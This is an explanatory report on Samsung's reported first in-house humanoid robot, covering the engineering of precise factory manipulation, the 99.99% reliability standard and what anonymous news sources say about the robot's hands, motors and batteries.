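# Samsung's first humanoid robot and precise manipulation for factory work

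## What precise manipulation requires of a factory robot

South Korean and foreign news outlets report that Samsung Electronics will show its first humanoid robot in January 2027 at CES, the consumer-electronics trade fair in Las Vegas. A humanoid is a robot with a human-like upper body, arms and hands, on legs or wheels. *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung intends the robot for precise factory work rather than dancing or somersaults. The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026) gives changing a lightbulb as an example of what the hands should do.

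Manipulation, in robotics, means changing an object's position or state by touching it, for example by grasping a screw and driving it into a thread. It counts as precise when small errors of position or force make the task fail or damage the part. MoneyToday's *'Snap, Click' Samsung Robot Unveiled..No Tae-moon Inspects It Personally* explains that walking and balancing require control of the whole body, whereas a hand must also detect contact with an object at once and adjust its force in real time. A walking robot meets much the same floor at every step, and a foot that lands a centimetre off usually does no harm, but a connector that lands half a millimetre off does not go in, and pushing it again may damage it. TechSpot's *Samsung to showcase its first humanoid robot at CES in January* (2026) describes walking and balancing as standard demonstrations by now, and repeatedly handling parts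 without dropping or misplacing them as much harder.

### One small part, step by step

To install a camera module in a phone, for example, the robot has to press a connector into a socket on the circuit board. The module is a block about the size of a fingernail, and the connector is at the end of a short flexible ribbon attached to it.

The robot first has to find the module. It uses its cameras to estimate where the part is and which way up, but the estimate is usually a little wrong because glossy surfaces cause reflections and one part can cover another. The robot then has to grip the module firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but not so firmly that it cracks or scratches it. As the fingers close, they may also nudge the module away from where the cameras located it. If the connector faces the wrong way, the robot has to reorient the part. A hand with enough movable fingers can do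 this by in-hand manipulation, which means turning or shifting an object within the grasp without putting it down. The fingers have to loosen their hold to let the part move, however, and it may slide further than intended. A plain two-jaw gripper generally has to set the part down and pick it up again from another side, which takes longer and adds another chance to miss.

Next the robot aligns the connector with the socket while its fingers and the module hide the socket from the cameras. An error of a few tenths of a millimetre, or a slight tilt, puts the connector's edge on the socket's rim. *InsertAnything* (2026) notes that even a small error of this kind during insertion can make the part collide with the rim and jam. If the robot keeps moving, the contact force rises. The last step is to check the connection, because a connector that has gone in on only one side can look much like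 a good one, pass an electrical test and work loose months later.

*Facet-0* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work more finely. It describes a robot-control model from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained on about 1,000 hours of recordings of robots installing processors, memory, disks and graphics cards in computers. The paper splits each task into seven phases (approach, align, insert, press, seat, fasten, retreat) and treats the five between approach and retreat as critical. Moments of contact make up a minority of the recordings but carry most of the information about whether the job succeeded. Peak forces fell into two clusters, and seating a part took roughly ten times the force of aligning it, so one fixed force setting will not work for the whole task.

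A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint or hand can move. A hinge has one, while a loose object in space has six because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six to bring its hand to any point in reach at any angle. The fingers add further degrees of freedom, which in-hand manipulation depends on. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. The market-research firm TrendForce lists its components as a motor, a controller and a reducer, which is gearing that reduces speed to increase torque. Actuators can move fingers directly, through cables, or through rigid bars.

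Tactile sensing measures contact and force at the surface of the hand. When the fingers block the cameras' view of the part, it supplies some of the missing information, such as whether the module is slipping or which edge of the connector touched first. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) applies tactile sensing to assembly with tolerances below a millimetre.

### Why position control fails once parts touch

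Most industrial arms use position control. The controller compares each joint's actual position with its programmed position and drives the motors to reduce the difference. In *Robot Modeling and Control*, Spong, Hutchinson and Vidyasagar (2020) consider this adequate for moving materials, spray painting and spot welding, where the arm hardly presses on anything. They distinguish these tasks from assembly and grinding because the latter two involve extensive contact.

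*Force Control*, a handbook chapter by Villani and De Schutter (2007), describes how a small planning error brings the part into contact with an obstacle, which pushes the arm off its path. The controller pushes back to correct the deviation, and force builds until the motors reach their limit or something breaks. Stiff surroundings and accurate position control make this more likely, so making the arm more accurate does not solve the problem by itself.

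The simplest version of the effect is a spring:

force = stiffness × position error

As an illustration, an arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre would press a connector that is half a millimetre out of place against the rim with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. At 2 newtons per millimetre, the same error would produce 1 newton. But a soft arm strays more easily from its path, so Villani and De Schutter recommend low stiffness in the directions where the arm will make contact and high stiffness in the others.

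According to Villani and De Schutter, a robot could avoid this problem through accuracy alone if its positioning were about ten times finer than the tolerance of the parts. *A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) includes a test with a 16 mm peg and a 16.8 mm hole, which leaves 0.4 mm on each side. By their rule, position control alone would need an accuracy of about 0.04 mm. That figure has to cover every source of error, including errors in where the hole is and how the peg sits in the gripper. The clearances inside a phone are often tighter.

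The usual solution is force control, which regulates how hard the robot pushes as well as where it goes. One form, impedance control, makes the arm behave like a mass on a spring with a damper, with settings that engineers can adjust. Another, hybrid control, regulates force in some directions and position in others, such as force along the axis of the hole and position along the other axes. Both work better with a force sensor. In most applications the sensor is at the wrist and measures three forces and three torques, but designers can also put sensors in the fingertips.

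*Delta6* (2026), which presents a low-cost force-sensing tool for robot arms, describes such an insertion. The arm lowers the peg until it senses light contact with the rim. It then moves the peg in a widening spiral, keeping the pressure light and constant, and twists it slightly back and forth so that square and hexagonal pegs can line up with the hole. When the pressure suddenly drops, the peg has reached the hole. The arm then inserts it in tiny steps while keeping sideways forces and torques near zero.

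The method tolerates a poor first guess, but searching takes time. In the test with the 16 mm peg, successful insertions took an average of 6.6 seconds with the new controller, compared with 19 and 30 seconds with two others. If a factory allowed ten seconds for the entire task, only the new controller would be fast enough, and it would leave about 3.4 seconds for finding and grasping.

A springy wrist can also help mechanically by letting the part slide into place by itself. Villani and De Schutter describe it as cheap and much faster than any correction by computer, but each task needs its own device, and the device can absorb only small errors. They advise combining some springiness with active force control, because feedback always arrives after the error has occurred. This suggests that soft fingertips and slightly yielding joints matter as much as good sensors for a humanoid hand's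 precision.

### Fixed positions, loose parts and cables

Ordinary industrial robots already do a lot of precise work without skilled hands, because engineers remove most of the uncertainty before the robot moves. Trays, feeders and clamps position every part at the same place and angle, the arm repeats one path, and a springy wrist or a simple force routine compensates for the remaining error. Much of the precision comes from the fixtures. When a factory makes one product in large numbers, unchanged for years, this arrangement is hard to improve on, and a humanoid has little to add.

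Product changes are expensive. A line that handles several phone models needs trays, grippers and programs for each, and often new force settings too. Insertion methods based on a mathematical model of the contact typically need accurate models of the objects and often work only with particular types, according to *From Reach to Insert*. Learned methods adapt more easily, but results so far are modest. After ten demonstrations and three hours of further training, Deng and colleagues' system succeeded 45% of the time with a computer part new to it, compared with 5% for the best competing method.

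Parts lying loose in a bin have no fixed starting position. For each pick, the robot has to find a part and work out how to grasp it, with the part at an unpredictable angle and other parts in the way.

Cables are harder still, because they change shape as the robot handles them. A secure grip on a rigid part fixes the position of its far end, but when a robot grips a cable a few centimetres from its plug, the plug can still droop, twist or spring aside. Laundry is hard for the same reason. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, ranks folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots, ahead of a backflip. Humanoid.guide's *Samsung reorganizes robotics teams for humanoid robots* relays a report that Samsung Research, the company's research arm, recently developed a way for robots to assemble and insert electrical cables. There is no word yet on whether it works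 reliably on a real line.

### The 99.99% standard

A robot needs a 99.99% success rate before it can go on a factory line, according to Kris Hauser, who leads the robotics lab in Samsung's Robotics eXperience (RX) office. Samsung set up the office in July 2026 under co-CEO TM Roh. Hauser told Reuters in September that a factory owner would laugh at a robot with a 99% success rate. "This is a very punishing kind of game," he said. Reuters repeated the remarks in a 29 November story, which AsiaOne published as *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026).

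This is one manager's account of what customers demand, not a published industry norm or a result Samsung claims for its robot, and the quoted remark doesn't specify what counts as one attempt. Macken, the chief executive of Workr Robotics, made a similar general point, telling Robotics and Automation News (2026) that factory operators care far less about whether a robot can reason than about whether it can do a specific task accurately and repeatedly for an entire shift. Workr sells automation for repetitive jobs, so Macken has a commercial reason to say this, but the arithmetic supports both claims.

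Suppose a workstation repeats its task 3,000 times in an eight-hour shift. Its cycle time, the time allowed for one repetition, is then 9.6 seconds. The table shows what different success rates would mean, assuming that failures are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures in a 3,000-cycle shift | Success of a job with 20 such steps | Attempts without a failure needed to show the rate, at 95% confidence |
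| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 30 | 82% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.3, or about one every three shifts | 99.8% | about 30,000 |

At a 99% success rate, then, the station fails about once every 16 minutes. If a worker has to clear a jam after each failure, someone still has to stay nearby. A failure can also cost more than the part the robot is holding, since a bent socket may ruin a circuit board that already carries most of the phone's value.

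The third column matters for any job longer than a single pick. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the job to succeed 99.99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 200,000 attempts. Research systems are far from this. Deng and colleagues report a mean success rate of 82% on five computer-assembly tasks with sub-millimetre tolerances, against 15% for the strongest competing method. That is a large advance for the field, but it would still mean 540 failures on a 3,000-cycle shift.

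Retries can close part of the gap. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would reach 99.99% with a second try, provided it notices every failure, does no damage and has the same odds each time. In practice, a robot that misjudged the socket's position once will often misjudge it the same way again, and the second try has to fit within the cycle time. One version of the Facet-0 system recovered from 81% of its failures, compared with 44% for a simpler training method using the same data. At that rate, if 30 first attempts failed in a shift, a person would have to sort out about six.

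Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.99% of the time takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99.99% has only a 5% chance of completing such a run (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05), and a less reliable robot has a smaller chance. At 3,000 cycles a shift, the test takes ten shifts. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000 attempts. To have a fair chance of passing without a failure, a robot must fail several times less often than the standard allows.

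Laboratory tests are much shorter. Each experiment with the 16 mm peg consisted of ten attempts, which is reasonable for comparing the speed of controllers. But ten successes out of ten show only that the true success rate is above about 74%, at the same level of confidence. Changing the part, fingertip or software can also alter the failure rate, and the count of attempts then has to start again.

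## What is known about Samsung's robot, and from whom

As of 6 December 2026, Samsung had not shown its robot in public or published a test of it. The company has discussed its robot strategy on the record, but almost everything known about the robot itself comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### From CES 2026 to the RX office

TM Roh (Roh Tae-moon) set out Samsung's priorities in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, the day before CES opened. The Korea Times' *Samsung seeks to connect 400 mil. devices annually with ‘integrated AI experience’* quotes Roh as saying that the top priority was robots for manufacturing, and that sales to businesses and consumers would follow gradually. LG had brought a home robot to CES, but Roh described home robots as a longer-term aim. Roh added that pilot programmes on production lines had already begun, and that Samsung would disclose more once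 robots were mature and reliable enough to work there. If Samsung shows a prototype at CES 2027 without announcing a factory deployment, it will be disclosing more sooner than Roh indicated.

Later that month Samsung told investors it aimed for "tangible" results in humanoids during 2026, according to a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In April it said it would consider acquisitions to speed up the work.

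Samsung announced the RX office on 21 July, according to *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth* (Lee, 2026). The office reports directly to the chief executive and handles long-term strategy, core technology and the business side. MoneyToday lists three older units that Samsung merged into it: the Future Robotics Promotion Group, the robot centre at Samsung Research and the Robotics Business Team. Lee Dongkun leads the office's strategy team. He previously led robotics strategy at Hyundai Motor Group, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

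Samsung also hired two professors, whom the business and technology site Verdict names as Kim Hyoun-jin of Seoul National University, who works on the control of autonomous robots, and Kim Ui-kyum of Ajou University, a specialist in robotic hands. The second hire is slight evidence of the emphasis on hands, and it doesn't depend on an anonymous source.

### The demonstrations in August and November

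Roh watched the office's first demonstration for executives in August. MoneyToday reported on 10 August that the robot operated a camera to take photographs, but did not specify the type of camera or whether the robot held it or used one on a stand. Either way, pressing a shutter button takes far less accuracy than fitting a phone connector, because the button is usually several millimetres wide and stops at the end of its travel.

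The board of directors also saw a demonstration, on 26 November at Samsung's research campus in Umyeon-dong, southern Seoul. According to Kim, it lasted about 90 minutes, and the visitors included the board's chairman, Shin Je-yoon, four other directors, Roh and the chief technology officer, Yoon Jang-hyun. One of the directors, Cho Hye-kyung, a former president of the Korea Robotics Society, reportedly asked at each stage what technological advantage Samsung had over others.

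According to the Reuters story that AsiaOne published on 29 November, the session the directors saw concentrated on full-body control and on picking up and handling objects with the arms and hands. Full-body control, or whole-body control, means coordinating all of a robot's joints at once, so that the torso and base compensate when the arms reach out with a load. Careful handwork also requires it, since a swaying body moves the hands. Reuters' source said the session stressed hands because a humanoid in a factory must reliably grasp, turn and reposition objects, which remains a key difficulty for such robots.

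Neither Kim nor Reuters reports which objects the robot handled, how many attempts it made, how many failed, or whether it acted on its own or under remote control. The last detail matters a lot because a skilled operator can make a robot hand look dexterous even if the robot's own software could not do the task. The directors may well have seen good hardware, but they could not have learned from 90 minutes of demonstrations whether the robot was anywhere near the 99.99% success rate that Hauser says factories demand.

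In *삼성·LG 휴머노이드 CES 출격…'일하는 로봇' 경쟁 본격화*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) writes that Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, watched the robot and reacted with satisfaction. The report gives no separate date, and Kim does not name Lee among the visitors on 26 November, so he may have been another guest at the second demonstration or attended a third.

Samsung will probably show the robot publicly at CES 2027, which runs from 6 to 9 January. The Korea Daily, relaying the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, reports that Samsung will ship the robot to the United States in mid-December and have it screw in a lightbulb at the show.

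### How strong the evidence is

Samsung's own statements are the most authoritative source, though they cover less than the others. They show that the company is developing humanoids, wants them in factories before homes, and has planned since March to bring them into its plants by 2030. Hauser added in September that Samsung also hopes in the longer term to make robots that do chores and help older people. None of these statements describes the robot that Samsung is expected to show in January.

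The most carefully sourced account of the robot itself is the Reuters story on AsiaOne, which relies on one person "familiar with the matter". According to Reuters, the person asked for anonymity because Samsung had not yet unveiled the prototype. Samsung declined to comment. The person probably knows what happened at the demonstration, but people who talk about an unannounced product often want it to look good, which is a reason to trust the date and the programme more than any impression of how well the robot did.

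Kim agrees with Reuters on the date, the place and Roh's attendance, and adds the length of the session and the list of directors, so the article is more than a copy of the Reuters story. But Kim attributes the account to "industry sources", who could be Samsung employees, suppliers or analysts, and may include the person who spoke to Reuters. TechSpot retells the Reuters story and labels it "Rumor mill". Many of the articles in circulation are similar retellings, so their number is a poor guide to how many people have seen the robot.

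The Korea Daily's details are second-hand. The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026), a Yonhap news agency story, has slightly more direct sourcing. It quotes an unnamed Samsung official as well as industry officials.

Translation also introduces errors. The machine-translated English version of MoneyToday's August article gives an investment bank's forecast for the humanoid market in 2050 as 5 trillion won, followed in brackets by 7,100 trillion won. The first figure should be in dollars. A mistranslated technical term about a hand or a motor would be much harder to spot than this error.

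The pictures in news reports don't show the new robot either, so they don't reveal its size, fingers or legs. *삼성 휴머노이드 CES서 베일 벗는다* (강, 2026), a report on the South Korean site Newsway, carries an image that its caption credits to ChatGPT. Other outlets use photographs of robots from Rainbow Robotics, whose largest shareholder is Samsung.

### One robot or two

Reuters and The Korea Daily describe a single robot. But on 30 November, Matei (2026) reported that there may be two, called HE and HR, in *Samsung may unveil its HE and HR next-gen robots at CES 2027* on SamMobile, a site about Samsung products. A day later, 박 also reported two robots, both developed by Samsung itself, but wrote that the company had not yet chosen a name for its humanoid. HE and HR might therefore be project codes, provisional names or a mistake. Samsung has not commented on them publicly.

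Of these reports, only The Korea Herald's describes different jobs for the two robots. Industry officials told Yonhap that Samsung is developing a relatively compact model for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force. The report doesn't use the names HE and HR, and nobody has publicly matched either name to either model. It is also unclear which model the board saw on 26 November.

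박 writes that Samsung plans to show both robots, but the Samsung official quoted by Yonhap said only that the company "could potentially unveil both robots at CES 2027".

It is also uncertain whether Samsung's robot has legs. According to a subheading in another Newsway report, *'CES 2027' 한 달 앞으로···삼성·LG, '휴머노이드 로봇' 경쟁 본격화* (고, 2026), Samsung and LG will both present humanoids that walk on two feet. LG's own invitation supports this for LG, since it shows a robot standing on two legs, but Samsung has released nothing comparable. The full-body control that Reuters mentions would suit a walking robot, but a robot with a jointed torso on a wheeled base needs it too. At least one of Samsung's robots therefore probably has two legs, but this is not confirmed, and the compact model could differ from the human-sized one.

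### Rainbow Robotics and the word "first"

Samsung already has a close connection to a working humanoid through Rainbow Robotics, a publicly listed South Korean company. Rainbow makes the RB-Y1, which has a human-like upper body and two arms on a wheeled base. On 31 December 2024 Samsung announced that it was raising its stake in Rainbow from 14.71% to 35%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Strengthens Robot Business Fully... Becomes Largest Shareholder of Rainbow Robotics*. It exercised a call option, a right to buy more shares on terms agreed in advance. At the same time it created the Future Robotics Promotion Group, which later became part of the RX office, and recruited Oh Joon-ho, an honorary professor at the Korean technical university KAIST, to lead it.

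The new machine is Samsung's "first humanoid robot" in the sense that it is the first Samsung has developed itself. Kim calls it Samsung's "first in-house developed humanoid robot", and 박 writes that Samsung has never before brought a humanoid of its own development to CES. The RB-Y1 is also a humanoid, if humanoids can have wheels, but the same iNews24 article, which shows a picture of it, identifies it as the product of a Samsung subsidiary. Shorter reports, including the one from Reuters, leave out "in-house" and so make the claim sound broader than it is.

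An industry official told MoneyToday in August that Samsung was concentrating more on its own technology than on Rainbow's, despite having taken control of the company. That fits the reports of an in-house robot, but it again comes from one unnamed person and does not establish how separate the two efforts are. Samsung has not disclosed whether Rainbow contributed joints, control software or engineers. Until it does, the published specifications and videos of Rainbow's RB-Y1 are not evidence of what the new robot can do.

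### The display and the batteries

The Korea Daily reports that the robot's face has a flexible OLED display from the affiliate Samsung Display. Kim describes a flexible display on the robot's exterior, presumably the same one, that shows the robot's status and helps it communicate. On a production line, it could let workers see at a glance whether the robot is running, waiting or stuck.

The second is a pair of batteries from another affiliate, Samsung SDI, which the robot swaps by itself so that it can work around the clock. The fullest description is in Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026), which relays a report from the South Korean trade publication The Elec. When power runs low, the robot goes to a charging dock, ejects the empty packs and inserts full ones. Each pack holds about 40 cylindrical cells of 5,000 milliamp-hours and stores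 700 to 800 watt-hours. These figures are consistent, since 40 such cells at a typical 3.6 volts store 720 watt-hours. Two packs reportedly run the robot for two to four hours, which implies an average draw of roughly 350 to 800 watts.

Working around the clock would then take between six and twelve battery changes a day. Ubergizmo calls the work uninterrupted but doesn't say how long a change takes. If the trip to the dock and back took five minutes, a robot on a 9.6-second cycle would miss about 31 repetitions each time, and the factory would need a buffer of parts or a second robot to cover the gap. Changing a battery is also an insertion task. With twelve changes a day and a 99% success rate, the robot would fail to fit its own batteries about once every eight days, and a person would have to fit them.

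## The robot's hands: motors, joints and what is undisclosed

The most specific published figure for the hands is their motor count. On 6 December The Korea Daily, again relaying JoongAng Ilbo, reported 20 motors in each hand and 40 "across both upper limbs". The 40 probably covers only the two hands, because the arms need additional motors at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Samsung has not confirmed either number.

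### Motors and degrees of freedom

Twenty is close to the number of independent movements in a human hand. Each finger has two outer joints that only bend and a knuckle that also swings sideways, which makes four degrees of freedom per finger and 16 for the four fingers. The thumb adds four or five, depending on how one counts the joints near its base, for a total of 20 or 21. A widely quoted figure of 27 includes six more for the position and angle of the whole hand, which on a robot depend on the arm.

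If each of Samsung's motors moved one joint about one axis, the hand would have 20 degrees of freedom, about as many as a person's. But the number of motors in a hand often differs from its degrees of freedom. *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people respond to pointing gestures, used an artificial hand called the i-limb, which has six motors, two for the thumb and one for each finger. Each finger's motor bends the knuckle, and a cord pulls the next joint along with it. *Humans vs. Robots* counts six active degrees of freedom, which the controller commands, and ten passive ones.

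A hand can also have more motors than degrees of freedom. *Bioinspiration and Biomimetic Art in Robotic Grippers* describes an early research design, the Utah/MIT hand, which used 32 actuators to pull its cables. A cable can pull but not push, so a joint powered in both directions may need two opposing motors. With two motors per joint, 20 motors would control only about ten degrees of freedom. With one per joint, they would control 20, and the hand might also have some passive joints.

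In-hand manipulation can work with fewer than 20 motors. *Survey of learning-based approaches for robotic in-hand manipulation* cites a result that a hand with rigid fingers needs at least three fingers with three joints each (nine joints in total) to control an object in its grasp. More joints give the hand more ways to hold and turn a part, but they don't make the grip more accurate or gentle. The Korea Daily expects the robot to perform a "finger dance" at CES to show that its five fingers move independently. Even a six-motor hand like the i-limb can move each finger separately, so the dance alone will not show that all 20 motors contribute to useful work.

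### Three ways to move a finger

In a direct joint drive, each joint has its own actuator, inside the finger or right beside it. Small motors spin fast but produce little torque, so gears slow the rotation and multiply the torque. For a fingertip to press with 10 newtons at a distance of 90 mm from the knuckle, the knuckle needs a torque of 0.9 newton-metres (10 × 0.09). If the motor supplies 0.01 newton-metres, the gears have to multiply it by about 90, and by more in practice to make up for friction.

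The path from motor to joint is short and has no cable to stretch, which helps with precise control. The maker of one five-fingered hand with 20 degrees of freedom calls this arrangement "direct drive", a term that many engineers reserve for motors without gears. Repair can be easy too. *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*, a forum post by the maker, advertises fingers that a technician can swap by undoing a few screws.

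The drawbacks are weight, heat and a finger that resists being pushed. The motor at the knuckle has to lift the motors further along the finger, and the arm has to carry them all. A motor that holds a grip without moving turns all its electrical power into heat, and doubling the grip force roughly quadruples the heat, because heat rises with the square of the current. The gears also multiply the motor's inertia at the fingertip by the square of their ratio, which is a factor of 8,100 at 90 to 1. The finger gives way slowly when a connector touches the rim of its socket, so the hand needs good force sensing or some springiness to avoid damage.

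A tendon drive puts the motors in the palm, in the forearm or elsewhere outside the hand. Each motor winds a cable onto a spool. The cable runs over pulleys or through a sleeve, passes to one side of the joint's axis, and attaches to the finger segment it moves. The torque on the joint is the cable's tension multiplied by the cable's distance from the axis. A second cable or a spring pulls the finger open again.

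Putting the motors in the forearm keeps the fingers slim and light and reduces the load on the arm. Suppose there are 20 motors of 30 grams each, or 600 grams in total. Moving them from 60 cm to 30 cm from the shoulder halves the torque needed to hold them up with the arm outstretched and cuts their resistance to being swung by three quarters.

But cables rub wherever they bend. For a cable sliding around a fixed surface, the standard formula is:

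tension at the finger = tension at the motor × e^(−friction coefficient × total bend in radians)

With a friction coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, 73% of the cable's tension at the motor reaches the finger. When the motor lets the cable out again, friction acts the other way, and the tension at the finger can be 37% higher than at the motor. The motor's current is therefore a poor guide to how hard the fingertip presses. Pulleys on bearings reduce the friction. To the same end, the Stanford-JPL hand, another early design in *Bioinspiration and Biomimetic Art in Robotic Grippers*, used Teflon-coated cables.

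Cable stretch causes position errors. If a cable pulls 8 mm from the knuckle's axis and stretches by 0.1 mm, the finger turns by about 0.7 degrees, which moves a fingertip 90 mm away by 1.1 mm. A sensor on the joint can detect this error, but a sensor on the motor alone can't. Cables also wear out, and replacing one means threading it through the finger, setting its tension and usually recalibrating the hand.

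In a linkage drive, motors in the palm move rigid bars. For example, a motor turns a screw, a nut travels along the screw, and a bar attached to the nut pushes the base of the finger around its joint. A second bar can make the middle segment bend as the base moves. Bars can push as well as pull, so one motor can both close and open the finger. They also stretch far less than cables.

The bars take up room, however, and their leverage changes as the finger bends, so the same motor effort produces different fingertip forces at different angles. Every pin between two bars adds friction and a little looseness that grows as the pin wears. Linkages can also keep fingers from moving independently. *Humans vs. Robots* compared the i-limb with a three-fingered gripper in which bars connect two fingers to the thumb, so that one motor opens or closes all three. This design suits a firm pinch, but it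 cannot roll a screw between its fingertips.

Most human-like hands use tendons or linkages, according to *Finger Kinematics during Human Hand Grip and Release*, but some designs mix methods. *Design of a Multi-Mode Mechanical Finger Based on Linkage and Tendon* presents a finger that uses both, and the i-limb moves the knuckle with a motor and the next joint with a cord. A news report that names one drive type may therefore describe only part of a hand.

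### Conflicting reports about Samsung's drive

In August, MoneyToday reported that Samsung was developing a tendon drive. It named Hand Lab, a team in the Future Robotics Promotion Group, as the main developer of Samsung's robot hands. It also noted that 1X Technologies, a humanoid company in which Samsung has invested, uses tendons. In *사람처럼 컵 잡는 로봇 손…물체 접촉시 힘 조절하고 촉각도 갖춰*, written for the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026) reported that by mid-July 1X had shown a cable-driven hand with 22 degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist.

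On 19 November, Nam (2026) wrote in The Korea Times article *Korean tech giants take different paths in humanoid robot race* that the RX office was reportedly still focusing on tendons, and cited a Samsung patent application published in October. In the design it describes, actuators in the palm drive the individual fingers, and connected pulleys coordinate several joints.

Ten days later, two reports on the board's visit described the hand differently, with actuators connected directly to each finger joint. Kim wrote that this lets the hand rotate objects and adjust its grip. 박's iNews24 article of 29 November adds that it makes the fingers fast and flexible. The two articles appeared within about 90 minutes of each other and their details closely match, so they probably draw on the same source.

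Samsung may have changed the design. The patent application does not rule this out, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. An application published in October 2026 may therefore show what Samsung's engineers had in mind in early 2025. Companies also patent many designs that they never build.

Samsung may also have two hand designs. The Korea Herald reported a compact robot for complex tasks and a larger one that exerts more force. Samsung would have a reason to develop a hand for each, since the two jobs need different compromises between weight, strength and accuracy. A third possibility is that a source said every joint has its own actuator, meaning one in the palm with its own cable to the joint, and a reporter took this to mean an actuator connected directly to the joint.

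Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. The November reports deserve slightly more weight for the robot the directors saw, because they are more recent and concern that demonstration. The 20-motor figure also fits those reports slightly better than it fits the patent application, because pulleys that coordinate several joints reduce the number of motors a hand needs, and 20 motors would be hard to pack into a palm. They would fit in a forearm, though, so a tendon drive remains possible.

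The robot's appearance at CES may help show how its fingers are driven. Thick finger segments with visible housings at the joints would suggest motors in the fingers, while slim fingers on a bulky forearm would suggest cables.

### Kim Ui-kyum's published hand

The professor Samsung recruited from Ajou University has worked on the remaining type, the linkage drive. News reports spell the professor's name Kim Ui-kyum or Kim Ui-gyeom, and scientific papers use Uikyum Kim. *Integrated linkage-driven dexterous anthropomorphic robotic hand* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2021) presented a human-like hand called the ILDA hand, after initials in the title.

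Many dexterous hands need motors and other drive parts in a forearm or a separate box, which makes them hard to mount on robot arms that factories already own. Designers can leave those parts out, but then the hand tends to lose dexterity or grasping force. To make installation easier, Kim and colleagues used linkages to fit the actuation inside the hand, so it needs no additional drive parts on the arm.

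The ILDA hand is not Samsung's, and its strength, weight and number of joints are no guide to those of the new robot's hand. The professor published it almost five years before joining the company, and neither report on the November demonstration mentions a linkage drive. The recruitment does show that Samsung wanted someone who had already dealt with fitting motors, moving parts and wiring inside a hand, a problem that arises whichever drive the company chooses.

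MoneyToday reported in August only that the professor was about to join. That left less than four months before the board's demonstration, probably too little time to design a new hand, build it and get it working reliably. Any hardware changes from the recruitment are more likely to appear in a later model than in the one at CES.

### Foldable-phone hinges

Several outlets connect the hands with the hinges in Samsung's Galaxy foldable phones, but they differ on what Samsung reused. Kim writes that the hands use precision machining and assembly techniques that Samsung developed by mass-producing hinges. The Korea Daily goes further and reports that Samsung adapted the hinge technology for the robot's joints. *Samsung’s first humanoid robot could get a (literal) hand* (Mehta, 2026) likewise describes a mechanism from the foldables that improves the hands' precision.

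The claim about joints may be a shortened version of the claim about manufacturing. In 강's Newsway article, the summary credits "hinge technology", while the opening paragraph credits the machining and assembly skills Samsung gained by developing and producing hinges. A subheading in 박's 29 November article differs from the text in the same way. A reader of only the short version could reasonably conclude that the fingers contain phone hinges.

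A phone hinge would make a poor finger joint. It has no motor, and it needs friction to hold the screen at the angle the user sets. In a finger, that friction would waste torque and mask light contact forces. The hinge also has to guide the phone's two halves around a flexible screen, which no finger has to do. Samsung could reuse individual elements such as small gears or cams, but the reports don't identify any.

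Manufacturing skill carries over more easily. Play in a joint causes more movement at the fingertip the further the fingertip is from the joint. Half a degree of play at the knuckle lets a fingertip 90 mm away move by about 0.8 mm, twice the clearance on each side of the 16 mm peg in the insertion test discussed earlier. Better gears, pins and bearings reduce the play, and a robot with 40 motors in its hands needs many of these parts.

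Samsung makes millions of foldable phones, so it has experience in holding tolerances over long production runs and testing moving parts for wear. This experience could make its robot hands cheaper and more consistent than those of a company that assembles them in small batches. It would not help the robot find a connector or notice that a part is slipping. Competitors without a phone business can also buy precision gears from a specialist, so Samsung's advantage is probably in cost and scale.

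### Appliance motors and Chinese parts

Samsung is also developing its own actuators from motor technology originally designed for home appliances, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Developing In-House Humanoid Robots; Forms CEO-Led RX Robotics Division* (2026), which relays a report by the news site ZDNet. Mehta suggests that Samsung could use actuators identical to those in its appliances for the robot's larger movements.

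Most of the robot's joints are unlikely to use motors "identical" to those in washing machines. A washing-machine motor can be heavy and spends much of its time turning at a steady speed. A robot's shoulder needs a light motor that stops, reverses and holds a load, usually with a compact gearbox and accurate position sensors. Samsung could still reuse its knowledge of windings, magnets and control electronics, along with its suppliers and production equipment.

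This experience matters less for the hands, because a motor that fits in a finger faces different limits on size and heat from one that turns a drum. TrendForce does not mention finger motors, and the 20 motors in each hand could be Samsung's own or come from another manufacturer.

Where the parts come from has mattered more since 30 November, when China announced export licensing for some walking robots and for key components, software and technology. 박 reports that the rules take effect on 29 December, about a week before CES. Making actuators in-house would reduce Samsung's exposure to the rules, but the company has not disclosed how many of the robot's parts come from China.

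### What Samsung has not disclosed

Samsung has not published the hand's fingertip force. A factory would want to know the highest force the fingers can exert, how long they can hold it and how finely they can control small forces. Honda gives a maximum of 50 newtons for up to 150 seconds for its own multi-fingered hand. The time limit is probably due to heat, so a hand that can press hard for a few seconds may not be able to do so all day.

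It is also unknown whether the robot's fingers have tactile sensors and, if so, what type and how many. Honda, by contrast, lists 288 channels of tactile sensing in the fingers and palm, as well as a sensor in each fingertip that measures three forces and three torques. *삼성은 왜 중국 로봇의 '손끝'에 돈을 걸었나* (유, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column, discusses Samsung's investment in PaXini, a Chinese maker of tactile sensors for humanoids. The investment shows that Samsung takes tactile sensing seriously, but not that its robot uses PaXini's sensors or any others.

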